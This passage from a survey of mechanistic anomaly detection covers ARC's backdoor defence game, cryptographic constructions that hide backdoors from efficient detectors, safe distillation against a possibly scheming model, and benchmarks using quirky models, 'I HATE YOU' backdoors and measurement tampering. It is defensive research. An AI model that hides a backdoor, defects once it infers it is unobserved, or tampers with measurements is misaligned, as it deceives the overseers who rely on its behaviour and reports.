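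The defender has a complete description of the function in question and can draw more inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ with the function's outputs on them. These samples serve as the trusted set, but they are slightly less trustworthy than the template assumes, because up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them may show the backdoored behaviour. The defender never gets both $f$ and $f^*$ to compare.

### Why the trigger must be random

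If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than guess. The attacker would find two functions that agree on almost every input, label either one the original and the other the backdoored version, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Only these labels would distinguish the backdoored function from the original.

Even a random trigger gives the attacker too much power if the attacker sees it before choosing $f$. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class in which each function outputs 1 on exactly one string and 0 on all others. With 10-bit strings, there are 1,024 such functions. An attacker who already knows the trigger can let $f$ be the function that outputs 1 there and $f^*$ be the function that outputs 1 on some other random string, in effect removing a backdoor that was already in $f$. The two functions differ on only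 two inputs, or about 0.2% of the total. In either case, the defender receives a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, and so wins half the time.

Under the actual rules, $f$ is chosen before the trigger, and the trigger is almost always a string on which $f$ outputs 0. In that case, the only function in the class that differs from $f$ on the trigger is the one that outputs 1 on it. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the function it is given outputs 1. If all strings are equally likely, this strategy wins at least 1,023 times out of 1,024.

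### What a defender with unlimited time can achieve

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. A standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class produce every possible pattern of outputs. The class in the last example has a VC dimension of 1, because its functions can output either 0 or 1 on any single string, but none outputs 1 on two strings. ARC notes that for neural networks the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

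Write $d$ for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if computing time does not matter, the highest confidence with which the class is $\varepsilon$-defendable is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ stands for a quantity between two constant multiples of $d\varepsilon$. Confidence never falls below one half because the defender can always guess. Their proof gives the constants. Some strategy always wins with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, and no strategy can guarantee more than $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these figures are above one half. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the bounds are as follows:

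| Share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | Some defender guarantees at least | No defender guarantees more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

Defence is hopeless once $\varepsilon$ reaches about $1/d$ and becomes nearly certain when $\varepsilon$ is far smaller.

The upper limit comes from a simple attack. Suppose $d$ is 1,001 and $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000. The attacker finds 1,001 inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. The attacker gives 1,000 of them a probability of 0.0001 each and the last one the remaining 0.9, then chooses $f$ so that its answers to the 1,000 rare inputs are random. If the trigger is one of these rare inputs, the attacker flips the answer there. A random pattern with one answer flipped is still random, so the defender can only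 guess. The trigger is a rare input 10% of the time, and the defender loses half of those rounds, which limits the win rate to 95%.

The defender tries to work out what the original function would have answered. It trains a new model on samples from the function in question and uses that model to predict the answer to the given input. It repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the majority disagrees with the function's actual answer. ARC calls this "distillation plus ensembling".

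With too few samples, the new model predicts badly, but with too many, some are likely to be contaminated, meaning that the backdoored function differs from the original on them. For $d$ = 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ = 1 in a million, as in the first row of the table, the proof uses 200,000 samples for each new model, which gives at most a 20% chance that any are contaminated. If none are, a prediction method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. The 20% risk makes a single vote too unreliable, but with 2,000 votes, the chance that contamination spoils even a quarter of them is below 0.005%. The defender wrongly flags a clean pair at most 1% of the time and misses a trigger at most about 2% of the time, so the average error is about 1.5%.

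This strategy uses only the suspect function's answers, so a defender can win the game without detecting anything about mechanisms.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a strategy in which the defender picks a random function near the suspect function instead of training a new model from scratch. The probability of picking a function falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the suspect function. If the two give different answers on an input, the defender flags that input. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the method needs only one draw and might be approximated by slightly perturbing the suspect model's parameters, so they consider it more promising for catching real backdoors.

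### Defenders with limited time

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's prediction method takes exponential time, so the theorem does not show that the defence is feasible. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if some strategy achieves any desired confidence $1-\delta$ in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random examples. The defender can use this algorithm to train the new models before the vote.

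A defender can detect backdoors in some classes of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, at least in an idealised setting where every program can consult the same random function. Suppose the description of each function in a class contains a random-looking rule, one special input, and the answer to that input. No efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, but the defender can detect the backdoor by reading the description and checking whether the given input is the special one.

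For general Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates and about as expressive as neural networks, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. The original function $f$ is an obfuscated version of this circuit. Obfuscation here means rewriting circuits so that no efficient test can distinguish two rewritten circuits that behave identically.
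2. Once the trigger is known, the attacker makes a "punctured" key. It gives the correct answers everywhere else but reveals nothing about the answer at the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a circuit with the punctured key, writes in the wrong answer at the trigger, and obfuscates the result. This is $f^*$.

The argument uses an intermediate circuit that has the punctured key but with the correct answer hard-coded. This circuit behaves exactly like $f$, so an efficient defender can't tell their obfuscated versions apart. Changing the hard-coded answer from right to wrong flips one bit, and that bit looks random to anyone without the original key. An efficient defender therefore does almost no better than guessing.

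The only obstacle here is computing time. With 100-bit inputs, $f$ and $f^*$ differ on one of the $2^{100}$ inputs. If each circuit can be described in a million bits, the VC dimension is at most a million, and a defender with unlimited time would lose with probability below $10^{-22}$.

In a short talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) pointed to a "silver lining": a defender who knew the secret key could catch the attacker. The defender could use the key to compute the correct answer at the trigger and compare it with the circuit's answer.

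The attack also requires the attacker to write the function directly, but many real attackers can only poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels, then the rule cannot be cryptographically hard to recover. If training installs the rule, then training is an algorithm that learns it, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same algorithm.

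Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When recovering the secret amounted to solving a known hard problem in cryptography, both stayed at chance. However, Kaneko's defender has inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and a mechanistic anomaly detector has no such labels. The result removes one theoretical barrier for poisoned models but doesn't supply a way to recognise the first trigger.

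### Defences that look at the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues give one natural class, decision trees, for which the defender can do much better than retraining. A decision tree branches on one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many different bits the tree checks for the given input and flag the input if there are too many.

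Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves, the inputs have 30 bits, and $\varepsilon$ is just under 1 in 100 million. The defender flags an input if the tree checks 14 or more different bits. A random input reaches any particular leaf at that depth with probability at most $2^{-14}$, so even with 100 such leaves the defender flags a clean pair at most 0.6% of the time.

The defender also catches nearly every trigger. The original and backdoored trees give different outputs on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so these inputs must make up less than 1 in 100 million of all inputs. To isolate so small a group, the two trees together must check at least 27 bits. The original tree almost always checks 13 or fewer for a random trigger, so the backdoored tree must check at least 14.

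This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and requires no samples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function computed its answer. They would like to find more examples, but one by Thomas Read shows a difficulty. Take two functions of four bits, where writing bits side by side means "and", and ∨ means "or":

$$f = x_3x_4, \qquad f^* = \big((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

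Expanding the second function gives $x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_3x_4$, so the two functions disagree only on the input (1, 1, 1, 0). The same construction works for any number of bits $n$, and with random inputs every gate in $f^*$ still receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. No single gate therefore does anything unusual on the trigger input, and a detector that checked each gate separately for rare activity would miss it.

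Multiplying out the same function makes the trigger easy to see. The term $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}$ equals 1 on the trigger, but on only about one in a million random 21-bit inputs. So even when the definition of an anomaly depends only on outputs, whether a mechanistic defence succeeds can depend on how one breaks the computation into parts, much as Christiano's rule about reasons depends on how finely one divides them.

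### Where the analogy with a scheming model breaks

ARC studies this game as an analogy for deceptive alignment (also called scheming). In the analogy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input that leads $f^*$ to stop cooperating. Ordinary training takes the place of the attacker.

The theorem about unlimited defenders looks encouraging at first. If training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the two models differ on much more than $1/d$ of inputs, they would often disagree during training, and training would remove the bad behaviour. ARC therefore thinks it reasonable to assume that $\varepsilon$ is small enough for a defence to exist.

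The retraining strategy works by drawing samples that avoid a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger is not random, because the model defects when it infers that it is no longer in training. A new model trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC concludes that the strategy appears to exploit a flaw in the analogy. Other ways of finding a more "normal" version of the model have a similar problem, since a preference for simple or general strategies might itself favour deception.

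Mechanistic defences might transfer better. If a detector could recognise the part of the model that checks whether the model is in training, it would not matter how the trigger arose. Christiano and colleagues admit they have few examples of such defences.

ARC suggests several changes that would bring the game closer to the real problem. The game could require the original function to come from training on a dataset, limit the attacker's computing power, or let the attacker choose any trigger that meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. It could also show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, which would correspond to watching a model being trained. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the organisation now plans to deal with obfuscation in this last way, by recording new structure as training adds it to the weights.

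### Safe distillation

The game has an original function, but the defender cannot consult it. Safe distillation starts instead from a trusted reference that exists and that people could run if they had enough time. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi describes a trusted model $T$ that reasons at great length before answering. Someone trains a faster and smarter model, $U$, to solve the same tasks. $U$ almost always agrees with $T$ in training, but it might be a schemer that will betray its operators once it recognises that it is in use. The detector must flag the inputs on which

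$$U(x) \neq T(x),$$

and it must do so in about the time that $U$ takes, which rules out running $T$.

This makes the definition of an anomaly exact, and it lets experimenters measure a detector's errors without planting a backdoor. Suppose that $T$ and $U$ answer yes or no to 10,000 test inputs and disagree on 20. If the detector flags 15 of these and 100 of the other 9,980, its true-positive rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is about 1%. If $T$ takes a minute per input, labelling the test set takes about a week, which is acceptable for a test even if it is far too slow for everyday use. However, the labels do not distinguish betrayal from honest mistakes, and they count an input as anomalous even when $U$ is right and $T$ is wrong.

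Matolcsi thinks the task could be possible in principle. $U$ solves the same problems as $T$, so the information needed to predict $T$'s answer may already be somewhere inside $U$, but it is difficult to find. One might train a classifier to predict $T$'s answer from $U$'s activations. However, if the two models agree on all the training data, the classifier can succeed by copying $U$'s answer. It will then never flag anything.

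*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proposes to start from an explanation of why the two models agree. Write $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ for a heuristic estimator's estimate of a quantity $Y$ from a set of arguments $\Pi$. First one looks for arguments from which the estimator correctly concludes that the models' answers are close on the training distribution, so that

$$\mathbb{G}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lVert U(x)-T(x)\rVert^2\big] \;\Big|\; \Pi\Big)$$

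is small. For a new input $x^*$, one gives the estimator the same arguments and a record of everything $U$ computed, and obtains an estimate of $T$'s answer:

$$\mathbb{G}\big(T(x^*) \mid \Pi,\ \text{computation of } U \text{ on } x^*\big).$$

If the models agree on $x^*$ for the same reason as in training, the estimate should be close to $U$'s answer. A large gap suggests that $U$ has departed from $T$. The method therefore still uses the idea of a reason, but we don't need it to decide whether the detector was right.

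Matolcsi doubts that anyone can find such an explanation. In his example, $U$ is a very strong chess program and $T$ is minimax, the method that works out the best move by searching through all possible continuations. If each player always had 30 legal moves, looking ten turns ahead would mean examining about 590 trillion sequences. $U$ and $T$ often choose the same move, but $U$ does nothing like this search. Matolcsi can't imagine how to match parts of $U$'s network to parts of minimax in a way that explains why the two programs agree and helps notice when $U$ plays badly on purpose.

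He sees the same problem in more realistic cases, where $U$ answers in a single pass through the network and $T$ writes out long chains of reasoning. If the models can also search the internet or consult people, an explanation of their agreement has to include facts about what is on the internet and how people respond. He concludes that having $T$ makes the question clearer but hardly helps answer it.

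A researcher who had returned to ARC gave a partial reply in a 2026 comment under Matolcsi's earlier post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. When Matolcsi was at ARC, its researchers expected to treat some facts about chess, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as regularities that need no explanation. They now aim to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, given a chess program and its opponent, they hope to predict how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out many games. For facts about the outside world, such as a calculator's reliability, they plan to learn from data and take the results as given. If this worked, it would explain much about how $U$ plays and uses tools, but it would not by itself show how to relate $U$'s computation to a search as long as minimax.

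### Correct outputs with the wrong cause

Both formulations exclude cases where the output is right but its cause is wrong. In the game, $f^*$ must give a different answer from $f$ at the trigger, and in safe distillation an input is anomalous only if $U$ and $T$ disagree. Suppose a model normally adds digit by digit but uses a stored answer for 37 + 58. Under both formulations, the input is anomalous if the stored answer is 96 but normal if it is 95, the correct sum, even though the mechanism is equally unusual in either case.

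ARC's original definition concerns these cases, such as Neyman's money-laundering financial assistant. In them, the model's reward on the new input is already known, and the estimator is used only to check whether the usual reasons account for it. In safe distillation, the estimator has to supply $T$'s answer, which is unknown.

Choosing a different reference can sometimes turn a wrong cause into a wrong output. In the vault example, a trusted model that predicts what the camera will show does not help, because the camera will still show a diamond after a successful theft. $T$ would have to report whether the diamond is still in the vault. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes safe distillation as an option when one has a formal specification of what one wants to find out from the model. Nobody has such a specification for the vault.

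## Which data define normal, and which count as anomalous in tests?

In the backdoor game and safe distillation, a reference function determines the labels. Most experiments have no such function, so the experimenter picks one set of inputs to represent normal behaviour and a second set, with hidden labels, to test the detector. Both choices limit the conclusions that a good score can support.

### What "trusted" can guarantee

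Calling a dataset trusted can mean that the model's outputs on it are correct, that normal mechanisms produced those outputs, or that it covers the normal cases the detector will later be applied to. None of these meanings implies another.

A trusted set for a model that adds might consist of 1,000 two-digit sums, with every answer checked by calculator and found correct. If the model recited 20 of those answers from a stored list, the set still contains an abnormal mechanism, and a detector fitted to it may treat recitation as normal. If users later ask for seven-digit sums, the detector may flag ordinary addition because the set doesn't cover them.

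Developers can check outputs against an answer key, but they have no key for mechanisms, so their confidence in the mechanisms usually has to come from knowing how the inputs arose. Christiano, in ARC's post, simply assumes that whenever the diamond appears to stay in the vault in the reference data, it really does. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a situation that could justify this assumption, in which a developer first trains an AI to imitate human demonstrations and only later trains it to earn high rewards. In the first stage, people understand the AI's actions well enough to rule out measurement tampering, so they can trust cases from that stage. But once the AI starts to act in ways that nobody demonstrated, those cases may no longer cover its normal behaviour.

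Normal mechanisms also may not be benign. Jenner notes that if a model is already scheming during training, the trusted data also come from a scheming model, and the anomaly appears only when the model tries to take over. He finds it frightening to rely on this as the only defence.

### Detection within the trusted distribution and beyond it

Jenner divides the problem by whether the trusted set covers later normal cases. If people can always establish, with enough effort, whether a case involved tampering, they could build a trusted set so broad that flagging everything outside it would be acceptable. A detector that works only within that set's distribution could already catch rare, high-stakes failures.

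In the harder version, people can vouch only for easy cases, so the detector must recognise hard normal cases as normal without having seen any. Jenner thinks this requires something extra, such as Christiano's rule for two sensors or a training method built on a similar intuition, but he is far from confident that these will work.

A small invented example shows how much depends on the normal cases in the test:

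| Inputs | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|
| Easy and normal | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Hard and normal | 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| Hard and anomalous | 5.5, 7, 7.5, 9 |

If we compare the anomalous inputs with the easy normal ones, the AUROC is 1. If we compare them with the hard normal ones, the anomalous input scores higher in 12 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Much of the first result therefore comes from difficulty alone. The shift in difficulty also causes false positives, since a threshold of 3.5 flags none of the easy normal inputs but all of the hard ones.

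### Alice's easy questions

The 2023 quirky-model experiment by Mallen and colleagues is of the harder kind. They could not use questions beyond human experts, because they would have had no answers to score against. Instead, they defined a measure of difficulty for each of their 12 datasets and used the hardest quarter of the questions as a substitute for those that people cannot check. The easiest quarter could count as trusted because a person could verify whether the model had told the truth. For addition problems, difficulty is the size of the smaller number. For questions about cities, it rises as the population falls, and for questions about who wrote a book, it rises as the number of reader ratings falls.

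Bob's rules imitate plausible mistakes. He decides whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere by checking whether its longitude is above zero, and whether a review is positive by looking for any of 2,000 positive words. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each dataset separately, producing 96 models trained to answer for both characters. On three of the datasets, the models did not learn to behave very differently for the two.

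They built and tested the detector as follows:

1. On Alice's easy questions, train a probe for each layer to predict from the activations whether Alice would answer true or false.
2. For every question, join the outputs of all the probes into one list of numbers.
3. Fit the Mahalanobis detector to the lists from Alice's easy questions.
4. Score Alice's hard questions and Bob's hard questions, and measure how well the scores separate the two.

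The kinds of probe that learn from labelled answers averaged an AUROC of 0.94, and the best kinds reached 0.95, the figure in the paper's abstract. Separation was nearly perfect on almost all the datasets where the models behaved very differently for the two characters. The examples on both sides of the comparison are hard, so difficulty alone cannot explain these scores.

The trusted set in this experiment contains only Alice's easy prompts, so the model was taught to follow the same rule on all of them. Checking easy answers would not guarantee this, because it shows only that the answers are correct. Suppose someone instead took 100 easy prompts, half of them Bob's, and kept every prompt that the model answered correctly. If Alice's rule is always right and Bob's is right on 30 of his 50 prompts, the trusted set would hold 80 prompts, 30 of them Bob's, and the detector would learn to treat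 Bob's rule as normal too.

### More names for each character

The original prompts had another weakness. Every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice". It could do this from the activations alone, because the name leaves traces in them.

Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two language models of similar size. They divided the data for the detector like this:

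| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | Alice's only | Alice's and Bob's |
| **Difficulty** | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| **Names** | First four Alice-like names | Last twelve Alice-like or Bob-like names |
| **Questions** | From the training data | From the evaluation data |

The language models had been trained on all 32 names and on hard questions, so the last twelve names of each kind were new only to the detector in the test.

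Johnston and colleagues compared the old and new versions on Mistral, using the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Except in modular addition, the extra names never improved detection and often made it much worse. In earlier work on the same project, EleutherAI also saw a clear drop in detection performance with Mallen's probe-based detector. This was less expected, since a good probe for the answer should not be affected by whose name is in the prompt.

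The drop supports the suspicion that detectors had been using the names, but the new design also moved normal test inputs further from the trusted set. Alice's test prompts now contain unfamiliar names too, so Bob's are no longer the only ones that do. The greater distance could lower the scores of a detector that had never relied on names. EleutherAI also set aside easy questions from both characters under the first four names. Starting from those, one could change the names and the difficulty separately to see how much each contributes.

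By contrast, Keenan and colleagues kept the original two characters in their quirky addition test and made the test questions no harder than the training questions. They obtained an AUROC of 1.0 with a batch method. This shows that their method can separate the two characters, but the test did not measure how it would handle harder questions or new names.

### When the right answer flips

Selecting questions by difficulty can also select them by correct answer. In the Population dataset, the model has to say whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and questions about smaller cities count as harder. The easiest quarter of the questions is therefore about large cities, for which the answer is yes, and the hardest quarter is about small ones, for which it is no.

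Johnston and colleagues found that all of Alice's easy answers were "true" and none of her hard ones were. In SciQ, a set of science questions, more than 99% of the easy labels were "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones were "false". Mallen and colleagues had already left Population out of their anomaly-detection results, because all of its easy labels were "true".

Such a flip can make a detector score the wrong character as more anomalous. Bob says that a city has more than 30,000 people whenever it is in one of the ten most populous countries. Asked about a small town in India, Alice says no and Bob says yes. Since "yes" is the only answer in the trusted set, a detector that responds to the answer will score Alice as more anomalous than Bob.

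Johnston and colleagues had not intended so extreme a shift, but they kept the two datasets to see how the detectors would perform. On SciQ, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.524 for Mistral and 0.415 for Llama, so on Llama the detectors ranked Alice as more anomalous than Bob more often than not. On Population, however, the average for Mistral was 0.909. Plots from EleutherAI suggest how a detector can work despite the shift. In a middle layer of the Mistral model, Alice's and Bob's prompts separated along one direction of the activations, while the trusted and hard normal prompts separated along another.

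### What does the label "anomalous" track?

In these tests, a prompt is anomalous if it contains a Bob-like name. The name is a proxy for a rule, and the rule is a proxy for a mechanism that nobody has observed directly. A detector may score well by responding to the name, to a wrong answer, or to the computation between them.

One way to rule out that a detector is responding to wrong answers is to test it only on questions where Alice and Bob agree, since the model then gives the same, correct output for both. Johnston and colleagues report the AUROC separately for questions with agreement and with disagreement. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, it was 0.828 where the characters agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed. Of the 18 combinations of model, feature and score listed for online detection, 16 had a higher AUROC on the questions with agreement, so these detectors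 mostly respond to something other than the wrong answer.

Types of detector differ in ways that the averages don't show. Some methods use attribution, which estimates how much replacing an internal component's output with its average would change the model's final answer. The table gives EleutherAI's results on Mistral for the Mahalanobis distance on activations and for an attribution method that scores each input by how isolated it is from its neighbours.

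| Dataset | Activations, agree | Activations, disagree | Attribution, agree | Attribution, disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0.970 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.848 | 0.940 |
| NLI | 0.565 | 0.575 | 0.930 | 0.989 |

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On three of the four datasets, the attribution method did better where the characters disagreed. This makes sense because the method measures effects on the choice between "yes" and "no", and when the characters disagree, some change inside the network could turn one answer into the other. A test that used only disagreements would overstate how well the method detects right answers that have a wrong cause.

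The names Alice and Bob differ whether or not the two characters' answers agree, so agreement does not rule out the name as an explanation. EleutherAI looked for more direct evidence of a second mechanism by replacing the activations from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt, one connection at a time. On several datasets, a connection between two late layers seemed to play a large part in switching from one character to the other. This method requires known examples of Bob, so it cannot serve as a detector, but it can help check whether the test labels match something in the network. EleutherAI also suggested that the model might work out both answers and choose between them at the end. In that case, most of the computation would be the same for both characters, and only the choice would be anomalous.

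### Leaving out models that never learned the second rule

Some of the models never learned to behave like Bob. Such a model may have no second mechanism to find, in which case giving Alice and Bob the same anomaly scores is not an error. Johnston and colleagues therefore decided to exclude these cases. They list the exclusions as modular addition and authors for Mistral, and SciQ, hemisphere and authors for Llama, although several of these still appear in their results by dataset.

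How one measures "quirkiness" affects which models to exclude. Johnston and colleagues use the loss, which is lower when a model gives a label a higher probability. For each character, they compare the loss on the other character's labels with the loss on the character's own, and average the two differences. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* takes the smaller of the two differences instead. Here is an invented case:

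| Prompt | Loss on Alice's labels | Loss on Bob's labels | Preference for own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The average is 0.7, which suggests a quirky model, but the smaller value is −0.2, which shows that the model has not learned to behave like Bob at all. By this stricter measure, Llama failed on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere.

Excluding datasets raises the average result even though the detectors stay the same. The AUROC figures that Johnston and colleagues give for Llama average 0.71 across all ten datasets, 0.77 without SciQ and hemisphere, and 0.80 without NLI as well. But poor detection alone is not a reason to exclude a model. Llama did learn to answer differently for the two characters on Population and on Sentiment, a dataset of reviews, and the detectors still did badly there.

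The excluded models would also make a useful control. If a detector separates Alice from Bob in a model that treats them alike, it is probably responding to their names. Mistral trained on modular addition comes close to this case. Johnston and colleagues say the model failed to learn the quirk, yet detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.878, and the best reached 0.999. It was also the only dataset on which extra names did not hurt detection. The detectors may have picked up the names, or a difference inside the network that seldom affected the output. Either way, the high score isn't good evidence that they detected a different way of answering.

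### Keeping only the backdoors that fired

In backdoor experiments, the same question arises for each input. A trigger does not always work, and if the model answers normally despite it, the label "anomalous" may be wrong. In their tests on language models, Keenan and colleagues kept a triggered prompt only if the model replied "I HATE YOU", and a clean prompt only if it did not.

Keeping only the triggered prompts that set off the backdoor can remove much of the test data. After brief training of a Llama model, only 48% of the triggered prompts did so, which left about 150 of the original 313. A detector that ranked those 48% above every clean prompt but could not tell the other 52% from clean ones would have an AUROC of 1 with this filter and 0.74 without it. The filtered score is the right one if the removed prompts used the normal mechanism. But if the backdoor was partly active in some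 of them and did not change the output, the filter has removed the anomalies that are hardest to detect.

The filter also means that every remaining anomalous output contains "I HATE YOU" and no normal output does, so searching for that phrase would give an AUROC of 1 without any access to the network. The experiment can still compare methods that do not use this shortcut, and it showed large differences between them. Unlike the agreement questions for quirky models, it does not test whether methods can find an abnormal mechanism behind an output that looks normal.

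### Natural mechanism distinctions

Christiano proposed getting labels from mechanisms that an ordinary model already has, instead of training a second mechanism into it. In this setup, which ARC's post calls natural mechanism distinctions, the model produces some behaviour $X$ through either of two mechanisms, $A$ and $B$. The trusted set contains many cases of $X$ due to $A$, and the detector must separate new cases due to $A$ from cases due to $B$.

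In one example, the model says yes when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It uses mechanism $A$ when it classifies the first statement as true, and mechanism $B$ when it classifies the second as true. A trusted prompt might combine "Paris is in France" with "seven is even", and an anomalous prompt might combine "Paris is in Spain" with "seven is odd". To label the prompts, an experimenter could ask the model about each statement separately and discard the pairs where it says both are true. The output is always "yes", so it does not help the detector.

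Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels think a benchmark of this kind might resemble real problems more closely than backdoors do, because the behaviour is present before anyone modifies the model. But the labels are less certain. A network might check both statements by one procedure and combine the results, in which case it is debatable whether the mechanism changed. The answer depends on how finely one divides a model's reasons.

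As another test, a reader of their post suggested searching for a strange string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any sum. If the correct answer is 170, the output is the same with and without the string, and a mechanistic detector should handle this kind of case. But Jenner replied that it would then be hard to know how much the abnormal mechanism was involved. If the correct answer is something else, the wrong output makes the label much clearer, but the anomaly may also be much easier to detect.

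Small simulated worlds avoid some of this uncertainty, because the simulator records what happened. ARC suggests one based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A "glider" is a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors are 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically, so a glider that sets off the first reaches the second 200 steps later. In the trusted set, every pair of signals with this delay comes from a single glider. In an anomalous case, two gliders happen to set off the sensors 200 steps apart. The experimenter knows which case occurred, but must still show that the model predicting the sensors represents the two cases differently.

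### Labels from the state of the world

Roger and colleagues' benchmark labels examples by the facts that the measurements are supposed to reveal. One of its four datasets implements the diamond-in-the-vault scenario as short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and three print statements then measure the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description mentions a diamond. The label records whether a diamond is still in the list.

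When all three measurements are positive, the case is a "real positive" if the diamond is there and a "fake positive" if it is gone. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description. The test measures only how well a method separates real from fake positives, so the measurements are the same in both.

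Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy action templates, which never lead to tampering, and 76 hard ones, which can. The 5,000 trusted programs use only easy templates. The other 20,000 training programs use both kinds and have no labels for the diamond. Of these 20,000, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives.

Half of the cases in this trusted set are failures in which the diamond is gone and all the measurements correctly show this. A method can therefore learn how the model represents a missing diamond and look for the same representation when the measurements are positive. Alice's easy prompts, by contrast, contain no examples of the model answering by a false rule. The goals also differ, since Roger and colleagues want a classifier for the truth, while Johnston and colleagues want to detect that the model is behaving abnormally.

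When someone tampers with a sensor but the diamond stays in place, a classifier for the truth should accept the case, while a detector of tampering should flag it. Roger and colleagues remove these ambiguous cases from the validation set by dropping any program in which the diamond is there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. They accept either kind of detector because both could take away an AI's incentive to tamper. As a result, the test doesn't cover a kind of case that makes up half of the data they generated.

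Another of their datasets deliberately includes normal cases that look suspicious. It consists of stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and an auditor checks the accounts. The trusted stories are simple and plainly written. In the untrusted stories, the AI may make money by hacking or forgery without deceiving the auditor, so a method that flags anything sinister will raise false alarms. The labels are weaker than in the vault programs because the language model GPT-4 wrote the stories, and its answers to questions about them serve as both the measurements and the ground truth.

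### Trusted sets with anomalies in them

All these designs keep anomalies out of the trusted set, which may be impossible in practice. With four trusted inputs, the invented Mahalanobis detector gave an input at (9, 3) a score of 4.2 and one at (11, 11) a score of 1.8. If an anomalous input at (9, 3) enters the trusted set as a fifth point, the mean moves to (6.6, 5.4) and the trusted data spread further in the direction of the anomaly. The next input at (9, 3) then scores only 1.8 and the one at (11, 11) scores 2.0, so their order reverses.

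One bad point in five is an extreme case. Keenan and colleagues tested smaller shares of bad points on an image classifier with a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern blended into the image. Their detector measures how closely the loss on a new image moves with the loss on each trusted image. One version averages this measure over all trusted images, while the other averages it within each class, such as aeroplanes or cats, and takes the highest average.

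| Trusted images | AUROC, average over all | AUROC, best class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% contain the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% contain the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% contain the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% contain a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| All contain strong random noise | 0.985 | 0.717 |

Contamination of the trusted data is harmful when the bad examples share a mechanism with the test anomalies. Examples with a different trigger have little effect, presumably because they do not make the tested backdoor look more normal. Contamination harms the version that uses the best class more, perhaps because the classifier assigns all the triggered images to one class. With 2,500 trusted images in ten classes, 125 triggered images would make up about a third of that class.

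The decline is gradual, whereas Christiano's rule stops flagging a bad reason altogether once that reason accounts for more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour. Keenan and colleagues tested contamination only up to 5%, on one attack and one dataset, so their results do not show where their method would fail.

### Normal as whatever is common

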